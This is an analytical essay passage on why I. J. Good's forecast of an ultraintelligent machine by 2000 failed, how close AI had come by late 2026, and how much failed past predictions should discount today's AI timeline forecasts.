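Shannon's main doubts were about theory. He wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. He did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

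He did not object to the kind of machine Good wanted. In 1961 he had suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components perform a function together and no single transistor has a simple job. That is a fair description of a neural net. But he warned that such a computer might be "something very difficult for humans to invent", whereas Good expected it within the century.

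Good's learning rule strengthens a connection that contributes to successful activity. In a net with many layers, it is hard to tell which of millions of earlier connections contributed to a good answer. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, solves this by working backwards through the layers from the error in the answer, calculating how much each connection contributed to that error. Even then, large nets with many layers did not clearly overtake other methods until about 2012, when researchers had fast parallel chips and much more data.

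Nobody in 1965 could have been expected to foresee that history, or to know that the crucial method would come from calculus and not from the study of nerve cells. But Good knew that a method was missing, and he had good reasons to allow more time. In his 1959 lecture he had noted that Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the Perceptron, seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about it, and that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet properly reported the experimental results.

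### The collapse in funding

In 1969 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural nets had certain limits. According to the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural-net research "soon dwindled to almost nothing" as a result. Good could not have predicted the book, but he could have allowed for the risk that funders would lose patience, since his schedule depended on large grants and the field was still receiving small ones. Rosenblatt had received $100,000, a thousandth of what Good thought an adequate machine might cost.

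The collapse probably explains less of the delay than the shortage of computing power does. Steadier funding might have produced better training methods sooner, but powerful enough computers did not yet exist.

### What other sceptics saw

In 1961, John Pierce, executive director of research at Bell Labs, took part in a panel discussion with Minsky and another AI pioneer, John McCarthy. McCarthy told Pierce that his picture of computers was static. Minsky was ready to bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" He gave no date himself, but he was asking for the estimate that Good's forecast lacks.

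The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965, after Good had finished his paper. Dreyfus argued that people rely on context and a sense of what matters, which programmers could not capture in explicit rules. Muehlhauser found these criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, but said he could not know how he would have judged them without hindsight.

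Dreyfus's argument is weaker against Good than against most AI research of the time, because Good wanted a net that would learn meaning from experience rather than from hand-written rules. Dreyfus often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Taken literally, the claim was wrong, since language models run on digital computers and handle context. But the limits he saw in those methods were a good reason to doubt that the programs of 1965 would soon lead to general intelligence.

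### Whether any machine meets Good's definition in late 2026

No machine meets Good's definition of ultraintelligence, although AI now surpasses people at some very difficult intellectual work. The definition excludes any machine that some person can still match at even one intellectual activity.

Mathematics provides the best evidence of how close AI has come. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He said he had discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI (Harrison Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann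 Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

Alpöge and Claude together proved the hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 160 years. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by what the machine itself can do, so the proof instead fits the earlier stage he expected, in which people and machines work in close partnership.

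OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has also done well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence on the strength of the higher score, but the test's makers said they were not claiming that, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The comparison of actions was also with the median person, who is much easier to outperform than the cleverest one.

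People still seem to be better than AI models at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with these researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

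The test is a limited measure of ultraintelligence as Good defined it, because the correct answers are people's preferences. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested research judgement in another way. It gave six AI models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, which suggests that the models had not simply found good ideas that people had missed. Several of the six models were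 small or old, so the result is weaker evidence about the best AI of late 2026.

AI does better once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts the same eight AI research tasks, and a separate AI wrote the code and ran the experiments they designed. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result as the best expert on each task with 2.3 times less computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, unlike much research. Good's definition requires a machine to be far better than people, but even on these tasks, the lower end of the interval is only slightly better than the experts.

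## What the failure tells forecasters of AI

Sceptics cite Good's forecast against people who expect very capable AI soon. They argue that eminent researchers have placed advanced AI a few decades away since the 1950s, and that those whose dates have passed were wrong. They conclude that anyone who gives a short AI timeline today, meaning an early date for AI to reach a stated level of ability, deserves less belief than they ask for.

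Patrick Grady's online catalogue of 37 forecasts from 1958 to 2026, whose preface appears in The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, lists Good's forecast as incorrect. Grady writes that his purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication", but that people should view present predictions in the context of past ones. He quotes only the half of Good's sentence about the date, leaving out the claim that the machine would be the last invention people need make. The end of the century refuted the date but not the claim about what would follow once someone built the machine, so the explosion argument doesn't belong among the failures.

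A list of failures also cannot show how often forecasters fail. For that, someone has to collect forecasts whether or not they came true.

### The record of past forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year for human-level AI, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. The predicted years often differed by fifty years.

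They then tested two popular sayings about such forecasts. One is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy. The evidence was stronger for the other saying, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

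An honest forecaster could produce that clustering around twenty years, even though it looks like bias. Someone who thought AI had a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year would always give a median of about twenty years, whether in 1960 or 2010. Their mistake would be failing to lower the 3.4% as the decades went by.

The paper's most striking result, that experts' timelines looked just like those of non-experts, was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala had counted 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions in the 16-to-25-year range. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column of the spreadsheet, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of something like a model or an argument. An expert can do either, and Good himself appears in both groups. When Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's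 field, the groups no longer looked alike. Researchers working on general AI placed it 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. People who expect general AI soon may be more likely to choose it as a career, so the difference doesn't show who knows more.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but still considered experts poor at predicting when AI will arrive, partly because they disagree so widely and many have already been wrong. That conclusion still holds, because if forecasts are fifty years apart, most of them must be far off, whoever made them.

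Published forecasts come only from people who chose to publish one. A 1972 survey partly avoids this problem because it asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that (the figures are rounded). The first group had been proved wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, so a majority of the respondents were too optimistic, but the most common answer, more than 50 years, has not failed. Two years before the survey, Good had guessed that a machine far beyond human level would take 24 years, which was more optimistic than most respondents' forecasts for human-level machines.

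Muehlhauser also thinks that people commonly exaggerate the early hype. One of the best-known examples, which is in Grady's catalogue, is Marvin Minsky's supposed statement in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Brad Darrach attributed it to him in a *Life* magazine article, but Minsky denied saying it, wrote a rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Experts also did not keep promising human-level AI decade after decade. The database's compilers found only three published forecasts by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The failures of the 1960s had made many researchers cautious.

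His other objection is that the forecasts come from a few overlapping circles. He sorted an edited version of the database, with 65 forecasts, into 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close group of futurists from the 1990s, 23 from one interviewer's series in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. Those numbers add up to 75. The 29 is probably a slip for 19, which would bring the total to 65 and make the first three groups the "about 70%" he gives elsewhere. Either way, most of the forecasts come from people who read and talked to one another, or who answered the same interviewer, and a different search might have found a different pattern.

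### How much one miss proves

At Bletchley Park, Good and Turing measured evidence in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds on a hypothesis by ten, and three roughly double them.

Suppose that when sound forecasters call an event "more probable than not", it happens 60% of the time, and that when over-optimists do, it happens 10% of the time. An over-optimist is then 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely to miss as a sound forecaster, so Good's miss is about 3.5 decibans of evidence that he was over-optimistic. Someone who began with even odds should now be 69% confident that he was.

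The assumption that over-optimists are right 10% of the time matters little here. Even if they were never right, the ratio would only be 1/0.4 = 2.5. The confidence Good meant to express matters much more. If he meant 95%, and sound forecasters are right 95% of the time when they are that confident, the ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, or 12.6 decibans. Because Good chose such a vague phrase, his failed forecast is weak evidence against him.

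Between 1959 and 1970, Good gave four dates for the machine, and all four passed without it. Four independent misses would come to 14 decibans of evidence, or odds of about 26 to 1. But these misses were not independent. No such machine existed by 2004, which implies that all four forecasts failed, so the earlier misses add no further evidence.

The wider catalogue of failed forecasts has the same problem. Good, Minsky and Herbert Simon, another founder of AI research, all made early forecasts that failed largely because computers were too weak and nobody knew how to train a large neural net. Because those failures share a cause, they amount to far fewer independent tests than there are forecasters. Later failures are more damaging. In 1988, when the disappointments of the 1960s were well known, Moravec still expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. On the same assumptions,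 reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take six independent misses.

Good's failure counts against forecasters in 2026 only to the extent that they share whatever caused his error. Suppose someone starts with even odds that today's forecasters are over-optimistic. By the rates above, an event those forecasters call more probable than not has a 35% chance of happening. If they were certain to be as sound or as over-optimistic as Good, his miss would lower that chance to 25%. If there were only one chance in four that they resemble him, and his record were otherwise irrelevant, it would fall to about 33%. Good's forecast alone therefore justifies only a modest discount, whose size depends mostly on how closely today's forecasters resemble him.

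### Errors in the other direction

Recent forecasters have mostly predicted dates that were too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel he belonged to.

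Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem that Armstrong and Sotala had used in 2012 to show how hard it is to predict when an insight will come.

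Some of these errors are stronger evidence against the forecasters than Good's error is against him. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). AI achieved that score in July 2025. Because the superforecasters had been so confident, the result counts against them by 0.5/0.023, or about 22 to 1 (13 decibans), compared with a forecaster who had said 50%.

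Forecasters with short timelines have made the opposite error, predicting faster progress than occurred. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By the same measure, progress towards Good's machine has run at less than 60% of his pace, since he allowed about 37 years and more than 63 have passed. The proportions are similar, but at 75% of the predicted pace a two-year forecast would take two years and eight months to come true, whereas Good's is already a generation late.

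Most of the recent forecasts that underestimated AI concern tests with checkable answers. Todd notes that forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI has beaten expectations on these tests and still doubt that it will soon do everything people can do.

### What the forecasts of 2026 rest on

Two forecasts from 2026 show how far current methods have moved from Good's. The earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May. It asked AI experts and superforecasters when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a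 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their overall even-odds date lies between those years.

The later forecast has a much shorter horizon. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They meant roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. This second milestone is closer to Good's machine but is still a lower bar.

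| | Good | Forecasting Research Institute | Lifland and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milestone | Far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities | Beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than 5 times the cost | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks |
| Date | By the end of 2000 | 2050, if before 2100 | Before 2028 |
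| Probability | Above 50% | 50%, if before 2100 | 35–65% |
| Time allowed | About 37 years | About 24 years | About 14 months |
| Grounds | Personal judgement | Judgements of a panel | Measured trends, a model and judgement |

Definitions can change forecast dates by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for general AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition in the question. But definitions explain little of the gap between the two forecasts in the table, since the group with the earlier date set the higher standard. Timing explains some of the gap, because the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic.

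The first argument that current forecasts are better grounded is that they use measurements. Armstrong and Sotala cited Good's 1962 forecast as an example of one based only on the predictor's feelings. Lifland and colleagues instead extrapolated several quantities, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff and what share of research tasks it can do alone. Most of these extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in 2027, and the slowest put it in mid-2028. They also modeled how automation feeds back into progress. Among the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress, the median arrival date was February 2027.

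Current forecasters also get feedback, which Armstrong and Sotala considered one of the most important conditions for good expert judgement. Good had to wait decades to learn that he was wrong. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's report in November. The group therefore learned within three months that the model needed repair. That is a better way to work than Good's, but a model that has just failed so badly is a weak basis for predicting a date with confidence.

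The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems because, like Good's four misses, they are not independent. Several use data from one company, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their most important source. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's estimate that progress was 1.9 times as fast ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, most of the methods will give dates that are too early.

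A more basic worry is that a measured trend gives a date only after someone decides where on the trend the milestone lies. Good had this problem with the number of components his machine would need. The AI Futures Project had it with the "time horizon", the length of software task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). One reason was that he now thought the time horizon doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Another was that he lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

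A simple extrapolation shows how much each change matters. The time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours in April 2026. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, reaching a three-year horizon would take 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. Reaching a one-year horizon would take 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the new rate. Of the 24 months saved, 18 come from the faster doubling, which the data support, and only 6 from the lower threshold, which is a matter of judgement.

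When a trend is fast, a wrong threshold therefore shifts the forecast date much less. If the necessary horizon were a hundred times longer than Kokotajlo thought, the milestone would come a little over two years late. With a quantity that doubles every two years, as the number of components on a chip did for much of Good's later life, the same mistake would mean a delay of 13 years. This is probably the best reason to expect that today's forecasters, if wrong, will be wrong by less than Good was.

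Extrapolating a trend fails if no point on it corresponds to the ability being forecast. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed this among the "huge weaknesses" of its method, since it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to automated coding. Some of AI's founders made that mistake with chess. They believed, Muehlhauser notes, that a program that mastered the game would have captured the core of human thought, but Deep Blue proved them wrong. Current systems are far more general than a chess program, and the newer forecasting methods use measures closer to research. Even so, the ability to choose which of several competing projects is worth years of work may not improve in step with performance on the tasks that forecasters can measure.

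Some people who take these trends seriously still give later dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and notes that small changes in an exponential trend can shift a forecast dramatically. Williams sympathises with sceptics who expect slower and more uneven progress, but he thinks their best arguments are about its speed and scale, not its direction.

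In a June 2025 forum post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) worried that general AI might stay "just around the corner" for years, and proposed that people reconsider in 2028 if little had changed. A miss by then would be weaker evidence of over-optimism than Good's miss. If sound forecasters who give a 50% chance are right half the time, and over-optimistic ones are right 10% of the time, a miss would favour over-optimism by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, or 2.6 decibans. The reason for the miss would matter more than the miss itself. If the trends had slowed, forecasters would have to explain the slowdown but could keep their method. If the trends had continued on schedule and companies still needed their human researchers, the forecasters would have been measuring the wrong things.
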